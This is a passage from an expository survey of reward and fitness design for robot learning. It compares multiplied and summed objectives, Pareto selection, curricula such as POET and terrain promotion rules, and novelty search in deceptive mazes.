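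A product also does not need weights in the ordinary sense. Doubling one factor doubles every robot's score without changing the ranking, so a designer who wants an aim to count for more has to change the shape of that aim's factor, for example by squaring it.

The order of operations also matters, and Floreano and Mondada multiplied at each step and averaged afterwards. A robot that stood in the open for half the trial and pushed against a wall for the other half would have an average speed of 0.5 and an average clearance of 0.5. Multiplying those averages gives 0.25, but multiplying step by step gives 0.

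If one factor in a product stays at zero, the fitness score can't reflect progress on the others. Evolution would have had nothing to select if every random network had left the robot motionless. The best robots of the first generations moved straight ahead at about 2 mm per second, out of a possible 80, while most of the rest spun in place. This gave the best robots a $V$ of about 0.025, which was enough for evolution to start from.

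By about the fiftieth generation, the best robots drove smoothly and no longer hit the walls. Their top speed settled at 48 mm per second, although the formula does not penalize speed. Floreano and Mondada attribute this to the sensors updating only every 300 milliseconds. At full speed, the robot would have travelled 24 mm between readings, in a corridor with at most 65 mm to spare.

In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, the same pair removed the straightness factor, leaving $V(1-i)$, and gave the robot a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, with a charger in one corner. Spinning in the open now scored well only until the battery ran out. A robot that recharged could keep accumulating fitness for up to 150 steps, and the evolved robots learned to return to the charger periodically. The battery limit took the place of another term in the fitness function.

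### Weighted sums and their upkeep

Floreano and Urzelai warned that designers must decide how to weight each added term and whether to add or multiply it, and that the term can introduce local optima or a bootstrap problem. One of their hypothetical fitness functions for a walking robot, $2a + bd$, uses both addition and multiplication. Here $a$ rewards a chosen leg rhythm, $b$ is the distance covered and $d$ comes from a bump sensor under the belly. The robot gains fitness from distance only if it doesn't drag itself along the floor, but it gains fitness from the rhythm either way.

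Reinforcement learning researchers mostly add reward terms together. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares rewards for a running humanoid and finds four terms in the MuJoCo version, six in another simulator's and eight in its own. The exception is the DeepMind Control Suite, whose reward for a walking humanoid multiplies speed by two coefficients, one for small control signals and one for an upright body.

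A weight in a sum sets how much of one aim the robot may give up for another, and it has to suit the robot's size and motors. In *Bridging the Gap*, the weight on squared torque is 0.0002 for three small quadrupeds and 0.00000015 for the knees and ankles of a humanoid, less than a thousandth as large. The penalties for a single quadruped in *MPC-Injection* (2026) have weights from 10, for ending an episode early, down to 0.0000003, for squared joint acceleration. Some of these penalties overlap, so a designer who adjusts one weight has to consider the other. One term penalises any tilt of the body with a weight of 0.7, and another adds a penalty for forward or backward tilt with a weight of 2, so leaning slightly forwards is penalised nearly four times as heavily as leaning sideways by the same angle.

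*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) had an AI agent tune a quadruped's reward over dozens of experiments. In early experiments, the penalties nearly cancelled the reward for following commands. In the best later ones, more than 97 per cent of episodes lasted to the time limit. The total reward was a poor measure of progress. When the agent raised the two weights on command tracking from 5.0 and 2.5 to 7.0 and 3.5, the total rose from about 116 to about 155, roughly what the heavier weights would have produced with no change in the walking.

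Whether a set of weights works can also depend on settings outside the reward. *LoComposition* (2026) tested the conventional quadruped recipe, which combines tracking rewards, motion and torque penalties, and a bonus for foot air time. The recipe produced no walking with LoComposition's action scale, which determines how far a network output moves a joint. LoComposition's own method lost little performance with the conventional recipe's settings.

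### Products in legged locomotion

A sum dominated by penalties makes falling at once the best choice, and a survival bonus is one remedy. Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, found another. They trained a small quadruped, the Mini Cheetah, with

$$r = r_{\text{pos}}\,\exp(0.2\,r_{\text{neg}})$$

where $r_{\text{pos}}$ adds up the rewards for following the commanded speed and turning rate and for well-timed steps, and $r_{\text{neg}}$ adds up ten kinds of penalty, all negative. Take a clumsy beginner with 1 point of reward and 3 of penalties. A plain sum gives it −2 per step, so it does better by falling. The product gives it 0.55, so every further step is worth having. Ji and colleagues chose the form for this reason, though they also subtracted 10 when a collision ended the episode.

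The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each penalty acts as a separate factor, much as in the Khepera formula. But such a factor never reaches zero, so no single fault can cancel the whole score. The aims inside $r_{\text{pos}}$ are still added together. Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second and the robot stands still. It gets $3e^{-1}$, or about 1.1, for speed and the full 3 for not turning, a total of 4.1 out of a possible 6. A robot that follows the command perfectly earns more than that only if its penalties total less than about 1.9. In practice, the reward for standing still did not stop Ji and colleagues' robots from learning to run, at up to 3.75 metres per second outdoors. The reward still had 13 coefficients to set.

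Margolis and Agrawal (2022) used the same form in *Walk These Ways*, with 0.02 in place of 0.2, and credited it to Ji and colleagues. Ji and colleagues named no source for it, and none of their 23 references comes from evolutionary robotics. Margolis and Agrawal cited evolutionary work only for methods that produce a variety of behaviours.

Multiplication was not new to reinforcement learning in 2022 either. The humanoid in the DeepMind Control Suite already used it, and *dm_control* (2020), the software behind that suite, advised keeping every term between 0 and 1 so that designers can either average or multiply them. The Khepera factors had the same range. Independent rediscovery seems the most likely explanation, since multiplying is an obvious thing to try when two conditions must both hold.

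*HumanoidBench* (2024) multiplies terms in some tasks and adds them in others. Its hurdles task multiplies a stability score by a speed score and a collision factor, which drops from 1 to 0.1 while the robot touches a wall. Because the factor is 0.1 rather than 0, a colliding robot still receives a tenth of its reward and can learn from differences in speed. The benchmark adds terms in a task where the robot moves its hand to a target, including 5 points for coming within 1 metre and 10 for coming within 5 cm. If those two terms were multiplied, they would give no reward until the hand was within 5 cm.

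### Selection without a combined score

An evolutionary algorithm can treat each aim as a separate objective, because it can keep different kinds of robot in one population and compare them by dominance. One robot dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The robots that no other robot dominates form the Pareto front, and Pareto selection favours them without ranking the objectives by importance.

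Suppose robot A scores 0.9 for speed and 0.3 for clearance, B scores 0.6 on both, and C scores 0.5 on both. B dominates C because it scores higher on both, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so A and B form the front. Many algorithms also measure how much each robot contributes to the front. If each robot's scores are the sides of a rectangle with one corner at zero, the rectangles for A and B together cover an area of 0.45. Removing B would reduce that area by 0.18, removing A would reduce it by 0.09, and removing C would not change it.

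Keeping the objectives separate can find robots that no weighted sum would choose. For example, if three candidates score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives, any weights that add up to 1 give one of the specialists at least 0.5 and the all-rounder 0.4. Yet neither specialist dominates the all-rounder, and a product would rank it first.

In *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015) compared these methods by changing only the scoring and selection in one evolutionary algorithm, with twenty runs per condition. They began with a simulated robot in a looped maze and a version of the Khepera formula without the square root. Their separate objectives were clearance from walls and a combined measure of speed and straightness.

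With the product, evolution produced fast robots that turned on the spot at every obstacle, always in the same direction. They scored very well but got stuck in one part of the maze and visited less than 20 per cent of it. The weighted sum was sensitive to its weights. Giving speed a weight of 0.4 or 0.5 produced robots that moved and avoided walls. At 0.2 they only avoided walls, and at 0.6 they mainly drove fast. Pareto selection was no better than the product on the product's own score, but many of its runs also produced slower robots that followed a wall and explored the maze well.

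Selecting on the product therefore solved the problem as the score defined it, but that score was wrong for exploring a maze. Trianni and López-Ibáñez recognised the wall-followers as better by measuring in simulation how much of the maze each robot visited. That measurement could also have been used as the fitness function, but they left it out because the original Khepera could not determine its position. Pareto selection has a real advantage in that situation because it gives the designer several kinds of robot to watch and choose from.

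Trianni and López-Ibáñez's flocking experiment is stronger evidence against the sum. Ten robots had to travel far and stay together. With equal weights, evolution often settled on tight groups that didn't move, another version of the standing-still optimum. Some runs did so even with a weight of 0.8 on movement. Every run with Pareto selection produced flocks that moved reasonably well and stayed together. They did not test a product, which would have given a motionless flock a score of zero.

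They do not recommend separate objectives where a good fitness function already exists, because a single score concentrates the search, while Pareto selection spreads it over trade-offs nobody wants. But they consider such cases rare, and say that much past work in evolutionary robotics concealed how much effort it took to find the fitness function that finally worked.

### Helper objectives

Separate objectives can also help when the designer has only one aim. In another experiment by Trianni and López-Ibáñez, six robots had to switch off 18 lights scattered over an arena, and a light went off only when enough robots were within 25 cm of it at the same time. Fitness was the share of lights switched off. When a light needed two robots, some runs scored zero for many generations until robots switched one off by chance, and evolution then improved on that. When a light needed three, most runs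 never really got started, which is another case of the bootstrap problem.

The remedy was a helper objective, the average share of lights that each robot visited. With Pareto selection on both objectives, every run of the three-robot task produced a satisfactory solution. In the two-robot task, the helper made no real difference to final performance.

Adding the helper objective to the fitness would have been riskier, because visiting and cooperating conflict. A robot that never stops visits many lights but is seldom there when its partners arrive. Pareto selection keeps such robots early on, before any robot has switched anything off, and the designer can ignore the helper when choosing the final controller. Adding objectives to a single-objective task to help the search is called multi-objectivization, and other evolutionary roboticists have used behavioural diversity as the extra objective.

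Tim Brys and colleagues brought the idea into reinforcement learning in *Multi-Objectivization of Reinforcement Learning Problems by Reward Shaping* (2014), crediting evolutionary computation for it. They made each of several potential-based shaping terms the basis of a separate objective instead of adding them all to one reward. Such terms don't change the ranking of policies from a given start, so the ranking is the same under every objective and there is no trade-off to explore. The learner gains several running estimates of how good an action is, and some may guide it better than others in a particular state.

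The lights experiment worked for almost the opposite reason. Its helper objective ranked the robots differently from the task objective, so evolution could still select among them when every task score was zero. Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed this idea from evolutionary computation and fully credited the source, but their version works only for a step-by-step learner.

### Several objectives for one policy

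PPO trains one policy, and each update moves its parameters in one direction, so the objectives must be combined first. Recent work on robots and simulated characters mostly tries to make that combination easier to set or change.

*Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) sorts its reward terms into groups, trains a separate value function for each group, and puts each group's advantages on a common scale before using them. This prevents a group from dominating the others merely because its units produce larger numbers. It removes part of the tuning problem, but the terms within a group still need weights.

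*AMOR* (2025) postpones the choice of weights until after training. It trains a simulated character to imitate recorded movements under seven objectives, and gives the policy the weights as an input along with what the character senses. Training covers many different weightings, so a user can change the balance without retraining. Margolis and Agrawal had done something similar with gait. Their policy takes eight numbers describing how to walk, such as step frequency and body height, which an operator can adjust while the robot is moving. In simulation at 1 metre per second, trotting used 24 watts of mechanical power, compared with 35 for a policy trained without gait terms, although training had not specifically aimed for low power. The policy with gait terms tracked commanded speeds slightly less accurately on flat ground.

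Researchers can test such methods on multi-objective versions of the standard benchmarks. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Hopper* splits Hopper's reward into forward speed, jump height and control cost. Weights of 1, 0 and 0.001 recover the original task.

*MAPL* (2026) replaces hand-written reward terms with terms for velocity, stability and smoothness learned from rankings of 2,000 pairs of recorded movements. Training on the velocity term alone produced no meaningful walking, and training on all three scored nearly twice as high as training on the best pair. This supports the practice of adding terms, though not any particular set of weights.

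Constrained reinforcement learning treats some aims as limits. The designer asks for the highest return at which an average cost, such as the share of steps with a motor over its torque limit, stays below a threshold $d$. A common method trains on

$$r - \lambda c$$

where $c$ is the cost of a step, and raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above $d$ and lowers it when the cost is below. The algorithm thus finds the weight, and the designer sets a threshold in units that an engineer can check. Once the robot is safely within the limit, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and moving even more gently earns nothing, whereas a fixed penalty goes on rewarding the robot for doing less.

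Separate objectives and constraints have not displaced the weighted sum. The fully shaped quadruped task in *MPC-Injection* still uses a long list of weighted penalties, and *LoComposition* uses a conventional weighted-sum reward as its baseline. Because its own method and the baseline maximise different rewards, *LoComposition* compares them on velocity tracking, the terrain they can cross, energy used per distance travelled and how often they exceed the robot's operating limits.

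## Starting easy: incremental evolution and curriculum learning

When three robots had to meet at a light to switch it off, most evolutionary runs kept scoring zero until the researchers added a second objective. An older remedy is to give the robots an easier task first. Evolutionary roboticists call this incremental evolution, and reinforcement learning researchers call it a curriculum.

Incremental evolution and curriculum learning both address the bootstrap problem. If only one random controller in a thousand scores anything, a population of 30 has a 3 per cent chance of containing one. Until one turns up, selection picks parents at random and the population drifts, for about 33 generations on average. On one physical robot of the 1990s, where a generation took an hour and a half, the average wait would have been 50 hours, or nearly six years if only one controller in a million scored.

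A policy-gradient learner can stall in the same way. If every episode returns zero, a value function that predicts zero is correct everywhere, so every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change.

### Staged evolution, 1992 to 1997

An early example of incremental evolution was the six-legged robot in California whose trials a human observer scored. Lewis, Fagg and Solidum (1992) controlled each leg with a pair of artificial neurons. They first evolved a pair that oscillated, because walking requires each leg to swing back and forth. They then copied that pair to all six legs and evolved the connections between them, scoring how well the robot walked. A pair of neurons that oscillates a little is much easier to find than a whole network that walks, since random networks rarely do.

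Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, divided a visual task into stages for a robot at Sussex. The robot hung from a moving frame that carried it around an arena as if it had two wheels, and its camera pointed at a rotating mirror. They evolved the neural network's wiring together with the position and size of three circular patches of the camera image. The average brightness of each patch was the network's only visual input. The robot had to find white paper on a dark wall.

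In the first stage, the paper was 150 cm wide. The score was

$$E_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{20} Y_i$$

where $Y_i$ is the robot's distance from the opposite wall at one of 20 moments in a trial of about 25 seconds. Each controller had four trials, facing different ways at the start, and its fitness was the worst of the four.

Even this was too hard for random networks. Two runs made little progress in 15 generations, because noise accounted for most of the differences between early scores. The researchers then watched a random population, picked out a controller that moved forwards and changed its behaviour when the paper came into view, and filled the next population with copies of it. From there, two runs produced very good controllers in fewer than ten generations. (A software error had also turned off the touch sensors, which made the first stage harder than intended.)

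The second stage replaced the wide paper with a strip 22 cm wide, placed away from the robot's starting corner. The score became

$$E_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{20} (-d_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from the centre of the strip. Starting from the twelfth generation of the first stage, evolution needed only six more to produce a robot that turned until it saw the strip and drove to it. That controller also coped with new starting positions and smaller targets, and followed a white cylinder that the researchers pushed around the arena.

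For comparison, Harvey and colleagues ran the second stage alone from the same hand-picked start. Good controllers appeared after 15 generations, but they did much worse than the best staged controller on more general versions of the task. The researchers had so few runs that they claimed no statistical significance.

The staged run wasn't faster, either. Its two stages took about 18 generations in total, against 15 for the direct run. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to count training when a learner carries knowledge from one task to another. One counts only the final task, which here took six generations, and the other includes the earlier tasks. The first makes staging look faster, but the second is the relevant one for a robot that will be trained once for one task. The case for staging at Sussex therefore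 rests on a single comparison, in which the staged run produced more general behaviour.

A third stage put a paper triangle and a paper rectangle on the wall and rewarded the robot for approaching the triangle and avoiding the rectangle. Starting from the last small-target population, evolution produced a successful controller in about 15 generations. This controller compared two patches of the image, whereas the earlier ones had used one patch at a time.

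*Incremental Evolution of Complex General Behavior* (Gomez and Miikkulainen, 1997) tested this more directly in simulation. A predator had to catch a prey that it could sense only at close range. In the first task, the prey stood still. In the next few, it got a head start, longer each time, that took it out of sensing range, so the predator had to remember where it had gone. After that, the prey also ran during the chase, faster in each task, until it matched the predator's speed. Staged evolution solved this last task, but when the researchers evolved predators on it from the beginning, performance improved slightly and then stalled.

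They also had to deal with the loss of variety that staging causes. By the time a population has mastered one task, its members are nearly alike, which makes it harder to adapt to the next. So at each change of task they kept the best network and evolved a fresh population of modifications to it, a technique called delta-coding.

### Changing the task and changing the score

Gomez and Miikkulainen made the environment harder but kept rewarding prey capture. Lewis, Fagg and Solidum changed what they rewarded, from oscillation to walking. Harvey and colleagues changed both the environment and the reward at once, shrinking the target and no longer rewarding distance from the far wall.

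When the score changes, the controller that did best under the old score may do badly under the new one. Under $E_1$, a robot could do very well by driving to the nearest part of the white wall, but under $E_2$ this left it well short of the strip. The best controller from the first stage did very poorly in the second. Evolution continued successfully because another member of the population, which was worse at the first task, happened to be better at the new one.

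PPO trains a single policy, so it has no population of alternatives to fall back on. That policy may also have become less random while learning the first task, making it less likely to discover the actions the second task requires. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, but it suggests that a poorly chosen intermediate reward should harm a policy-gradient learner more than a population that still has some variety.

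If only the task changes, early training can still produce habits that have to be unlearned, such as a low, shuffling gait that is fast on flat ground and useless on stairs. But the designer rewards only the final aim throughout, so a behaviour that scores well at the last stage is good by that measure. Reinforcement learning researchers have varied many parts of the walking task. *DeepWalk* (2021) begins by commanding a two-legged robot to walk straight ahead at one fixed speed, then steadily widens the range of speeds and directions. The first speed is well above zero, to encourage walking rather than standing and to keep the robot from learning to slide. *Guided Curriculum Learning for Walking Over Complex Terrain* (2020) makes the terrain more difficult while outside forces help hold a simulated biped to a walking motion, then fades the forces out, and finally starts pushing the robot.

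Some changes to the score are harmless. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas et al., 2020) describes a method that at first accepts any reaching movement that ends near the target, then demands more accuracy as the robot improves. Unlike $E_1$ and $E_2$, the two rules are related so that any movement that satisfies the strict one also satisfies the lenient one. The first stage therefore cannot reward the robot for moving away from the final aim.

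### The other line, from grammar to robots

The machine learning literature traces curricula to different work. In 1993, the psychologist Jeffrey Elman trained a neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. It failed when he trained it on all the sentences from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple ones and gradually mixed in those with embedded clauses. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named the practice in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). One of their networks was better at telling triangles, ellipses and rectangles apart if it was first trained only on equilateral triangles, circles and squares. They suggested that easy examples present a smoother version of the problem, whose solution is a good starting point for the real one.

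Elman's result did not hold up well when Rohde and Plaut repeated the grammar experiments in 1999. Their networks learned at least as well from the full mixture of sentences as from starting with simple ones. In both studies, the networks learned from examples and got an informative error on every sentence, however hard. A robot that never reaches its goal gets no such signal, so the case for starting easy is stronger in robotics than in the work that curriculum researchers usually cite for it.

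Carlos Florensa and colleagues addressed that situation in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their simulated robot arms had to fit a ring onto a peg or a key into a lock, and received a reward only for success. Training starts with the ring almost on the peg. The program finds more starting positions by making short random movements away from those it already has. It keeps the ones from which the current policy succeeds between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. As the policy improves, the starting positions spread outwards until they cover those the robot will face.

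Suppose that success takes ten correct choices in a row, each with two options, and that one mistake ends the attempt. A random policy succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. If it starts one choice away from the goal, it succeeds half the time. Once it has learned that choice, it can start two away, and again only one choice is left to chance. Each stage takes about two attempts, so all ten take about 20. Real learners need many attempts to learn each choice, but the total still grows with the number of choices instead of doubling with each one.

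This procedure changes only the starting state and keeps the reward fixed. It needs a known goal state and a simulator that can place the robot anywhere. It does not depend on gradients, so it should work equally well for an evolutionary algorithm, as long as all candidates face the same starting states.

### Hurdles that get taller

Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, used the terrain to teach skills that other researchers had written into the reward. They trained three simulated bodies with a version of PPO that ran on many machines: a two-legged walker confined to a vertical plane, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The four-legged robot's reward was

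$$r = v_x + 0.05\,n_z - 0.01\,\|u\|^2$$

where $v_x$ is forward speed, $n_z$ is 1 when the body is upright and −1 when it is upside down, and $u$ is the control signal. The other two bodies had a few more terms, but for a given body the reward was the same on every course. The humanoid also got a survival bonus, of 0.02 per step. Moving forward at 2 cm per second earned about as much, so standing still was never worth much, unlike in the benchmark version of the task.

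The program generated a new obstacle course for every episode, and the policy could sense the height of the ground ahead. With no reward for jumping, crouching or turning, the planar walker learned to leap hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to duck under platforms, and the four-legged robot learned to steer around walls. Walking into a hurdle stops forward progress, so the reward's plain speed term was enough to encourage jumping.

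The robot received the reward only after it had got over a hurdle. Heess and colleagues note that training depends on the walker sometimes clearing an obstacle by chance, which almost never happens if all the obstacles are tall. They therefore compared two courses for the planar walker, one with low and high hurdles in random order and one with hurdles that got higher along the track.

The second course needs no schedule, because every episode starts at the low end and a robot reaches the tall hurdles only after clearing the low ones. A beginner therefore meets all the low hurdles first, whereas on a random course where half the hurdles are too tall for it, it meets on average only one low hurdle before it gets stuck.

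During training, Heess and colleagues tested both policies on separate low-hurdle and tall-hurdle courses. The policy trained on the course with rising hurdles improved faster on both. They show this for one representative policy, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Walkers and four-legged robots trained on hurdles also tended to cope better than those trained on flat ground when friction, slope or motor strength changed. A graded course gave the humanoid a way to start, but its results were much less reliable. Runs with identical settings produced very different gaits, some of them stuck in poor local optima, and success depended on details such as the rule for ending an episode.

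### Promotion and demotion

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adjusted the difficulty for each robot separately. They simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on a single graphics processor, with one policy controlling them all. The ground was a grid of square tiles 8 metres wide. Each tile had flat ground, a slope, rough ground, obstacles or stairs. As the difficulty level rose, slopes increased from 0 to 25 degrees, and steps and obstacles from 5 to 20 cm.

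A robot starts in the middle of a tile with a commanded heading and speed, which it keeps for an episode of up to 20 seconds. The rule is then:

- If it walks off the edge of its tile, it starts the next episode one level higher.
- If it covers less than half the distance that its commanded speed requires, it goes down a level.
- If it completes the highest level, it goes to a level chosen at random.

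A robot commanded to walk at 0.3 metres per second should cover 6 metres in 20 seconds. If it heads straight for an edge, it gets there after 4 metres. It moves to a harder level if it walks more than 4 metres, moves to an easier one if it walks less than 3, and otherwise stays at the same level.

This rule uses distance only to decide where a robot trains. The reward is a separate, fixed sum of nine terms for following commands and moving smoothly, so the rule can't teach the policy a wrong aim as $E_1$ could. The policy also has no incentive to fail in order to stay on easy ground, because PPO maximises the return of an episode and the demotion takes effect only in the next one.

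Moving robots to a random level after they finish the top one keeps the policy practising on easier terrain, which it might otherwise forget how to cross. The designer can also tell that training is done when all the robots have reached the top level and are now spread evenly across all levels. Total reward is not a reliable sign, because a policy that improves gets harder terrain and may earn less. Rudin's team switched the curriculum off for their experiments on the number of parallel robots because they needed comparable scores. They then had to lower the tallest steps so that the policy could learn without the curriculum.

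Training took less than four minutes on flat ground and less than 20 on the full terrain. After 500 policy updates, the robots could cross slopes and walk down stairs. After 1,000, they had reached the hardest level of every terrain type, and training stopped at 1,500. Each robot took 24 time steps per update at 50 per second, which added up to only 12 minutes of simulated time, or 36 full episodes. Together the robots accumulated 34 days. In simulation, the robots climbed stairs with 20 cm steps almost every time using the finished policy, and the real robot also used it to walk up and down stairs.

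Earlier learned controllers for rough ground had taken between 12 and 120 hours to train. Rudin and colleagues trained theirs faster mostly by simulating thousands of robots at once, but they also report that starting on easier terrain was essential. In *ALLSTEPS*, Xie, Ling and colleagues (2020) trained simulated characters to walk on stepping stones, compared four curricula with none, and likewise concluded that a curriculum was important for learning efficiently.

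Even with the curriculum, the team still had to adjust the reward. Some policies dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low until the team retuned the reward weights, and Cassie, a two-legged robot, walked only after they added a reward for standing on one foot.

### Why a population cannot simply copy the rule

An evolutionary algorithm that promoted and demoted its candidates in this way would penalize the ones it promoted. Rudin's robots all ran the same policy, so it didn't matter that some were on stairs and others on flat ground. In an evolving population, each robot has its own policy, so a mediocre walker on flat ground would outscore a good one on stairs. PPO avoids this problem if its value function receives the terrain as input, because the function then predicts lower returns on stairs, and PPO evaluates each action relative to that prediction.

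POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, avoids the difficulty by comparing candidates only on the same obstacle course. Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley, who came to the problem from evolutionary computation, published it in 2019. The program keeps a collection of courses for a two-legged planar walker, each paired with its own policy. It makes new courses by mutating old ones, adding gaps, stumps, steps or rougher ground. It discards any that are too easy or too hard for the existing policies and gives priority to those that differ most from earlier courses. It trains each policy on its own course with the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues. From time to time it also tries every policy on the other courses, and a policy that does better on a course than the one paired with it takes its place.

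In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into moving on one knee. The program moved a copy of it to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. After returning to flat ground, the copy went on to walk faster than the kneeling walker. A designer would probably not have planned this curriculum, because the harder task came first.

The same experiments include a clear failure of staging. Wang and his co-authors took the hardest courses that POET had solved and tried to reach them with a conventional curriculum, which began on flat ground and moved each obstacle setting a little closer to the target whenever the policy succeeded. On the most difficult courses, the policy got stuck before reaching the target. Training directly on those courses also failed. Increasing the difficulty steadily may include tasks that don't help the policy learn the next one, and the designer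 usually can't tell beforehand.

*Open-Ended Learning Strategies for Learning Complex Locomotion Skills* (2022) notes that POET and its successor had run only on this simple planar walker, and that a body moving in three dimensions could be much harder to train. POET's flexibility also requires training many policies on many courses, most of which the designer never set out to solve.

Milano and Nolfi's *Automated curriculum learning for embodied agents* (2021) brought the idea into evolutionary robotics under its machine learning name, curriculum learning. Their program records how well recent candidates do under each set of conditions and uses the results to choose conditions for the next evaluations, aiming for a suitable difficulty and for situations the current robots handle poorly. It beat ordinary evolution on two test problems with widely varying conditions.

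### Choosing tasks by the chance of success

Newer reinforcement learning curricula often select tasks by how frequently the current policy succeeds. *Kinetix* (2025), by Matthews, Beukman, Lu and Foerster, trains one policy on randomly generated two-dimensional physics problems, including simple walking and grasping. It favours problems with a high value of

$$p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the policy's success rate. The value is 0.25 at a success rate of one half, 0.09 at 10 or 90 per cent, and zero at 0 or 100 per cent. It is therefore a smooth version of the window that Florensa's team used.

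The formula also gives the variance of an outcome that is 1 for success and 0 for failure, which connects it to the bootstrap problem. When a task's success rate is zero, the outcome has no variance, so neither selection nor an advantage estimate can distinguish better attempts from worse ones. After training on the random problems, the *Kinetix* policy could go on to solve some hand-made problems on which a policy trained from scratch made no progress.

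A success rate still doesn't show which tasks lead to further progress. For example, a task decided by a coin toss keeps the highest possible value of $p(1-p)$ however long the policy practises on it. Simple rules also remain in use. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's successor to the simulator Rudin's team used, includes their rule for legged robots, with its threshold of half the commanded distance.

### What the curriculum surveys cite

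The two main surveys of curricula in reinforcement learning both appeared in 2020, and neither includes incremental evolution in its history of the idea. Narvekar and colleagues date curricula for artificial agents to the early 1990s. They cite work on grammar by Elman and by Rohde and Plaut, a 1994 paper on robot control by Sanger, and the paper by Bengio's group. The staged hexapod is older than all of them. Sanmit Narvekar and Peter Stone, who co-wrote the survey, worked in the University of Texas at Austin department where Gomez and Miikkulainen had evolved their predators. Their survey does discuss evolutionary algorithms, but as a way to generate tasks for a reinforcement learner.

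Portelas and colleagues begin earlier, with a 1985 paper by Selfridge and others, who trained a controller to balance a long, light pole on a cart before moving on to shorter and heavier ones. They then cover Elman, Bengio and work on artificial curiosity. They exclude population-based methods, citing as an example a 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues, almost certainly the one on POET.

The locomotion papers follow the same pattern. For the idea of a curriculum, Heess and colleagues cite Bengio's group and a 2012 paper on motor skills in animated characters, and *Guided Curriculum Learning for Walking Over Complex Terrain* cites Elman and Bengio. Rudin and colleagues are the exception. They cite POET, the only evolutionary work among their 30 references, along with *ALLSTEPS* and a 2020 paper on four-legged robots, as earlier evidence that automated curricula help with locomotion. The paper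 on four-legged robots inspired their curriculum, but they replaced its particle filter, which has to keep resampling and generating new terrains, with a new rule of promotion and demotion.

Reinforcement learning and evolutionary robotics probably came up with staged training independently, since the 1985 pole-balancing paper used it on a control task before evolutionary robotics existed. Evolutionary work later influenced reinforcement learning through POET, 25 years after the staged experiments at Sussex. By then, Milano and Nolfi were borrowing the word "curriculum" from reinforcement learning for evolutionary work.

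## Misleading scores and the search for novelty

Staging a task works only if the designer can tell which easier tasks lead to the harder one. Lehman and Stanley (2011) made this criticism of incremental evolution in *Abandoning Objectives* and attributed the problem to the fitness function. Fitness usually measures how close a robot has come to the goal, but selecting for closeness sometimes leads the search away from a solution. They call a problem deceptive when a reasonable algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time.

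Suppose a robot's goal is 6 metres east of its starting point. A corridor runs east from the start but ends at a wall after 5 metres, and the only open route first heads west and then loops round to the goal. Fitness is 10 minus the straight-line distance in metres to the goal at the end of the trial. A robot stuck at the wall scores 9, one that never moved scores 4, and one that has gone 2 metres west along the correct route scores 2. Selection therefore discards the robot on the correct route and fills the population with robots stuck at the wall.

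Unlike in the bootstrap problem, the scores here differ, but their order is wrong, so ranking them doesn't help. Standing still to collect a survival bonus is the same kind of trap. Policy-gradient learners can fall into it too, because a value function learns from what the policy has already tried, which gives no information about a goal the policy never reached.

### Rewarding what is new

Lehman and Stanley's remedy, novelty search, ignores the fitness function and selects robots for doing something different. The designer chooses a behaviour descriptor, which is a list of numbers summarising what a robot did in its trial. For the maze, they used the robot's final position. The algorithm also keeps an archive of descriptors that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty of a new robot $x$ is its mean distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

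$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$th nearest descriptor. Robots with high novelty become parents, and any whose novelty exceeds a threshold enter the archive. The algorithm uses the goal only to stop the search once a robot reaches it.

Suppose earlier robots in the example ended at 0, 4.5, 4.8 and 5 metres, and $k$ is 2:

| New robot ends at | Fitness | Distances to two nearest neighbours | Novelty |
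|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 m, in the dead end | 8.9 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −2 m, on the correct route | 2 | 2 and 6.5 | 4.25 |

Scoring robots by novelty reverses this ranking. Once several robots have ended near −2 metres, that spot is no longer novel, and the search moves on, either further along the route or somewhere useless. Novelty search doesn't use the direction of the goal, so it relies on the number of different behaviours being manageable.

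### The maze and the biped

Lehman and Stanley tested this with a simulated robot that had six distance sensors and a rough compass pointing to the goal. They evolved its network with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. In each of two mazes, they ran the same algorithm with three kinds of selection, 40 times each, for up to 250,000 trials:

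| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Mean trials needed | Hard maze solved | Mean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. The random condition also shows that novelty search does not succeed just by wandering. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) later reported a similar result in an even more deceptive maze, where selection on the objective failed in all 100 runs and novelty search succeeded in 48. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from predictions based on recent generations, succeeded in 67.

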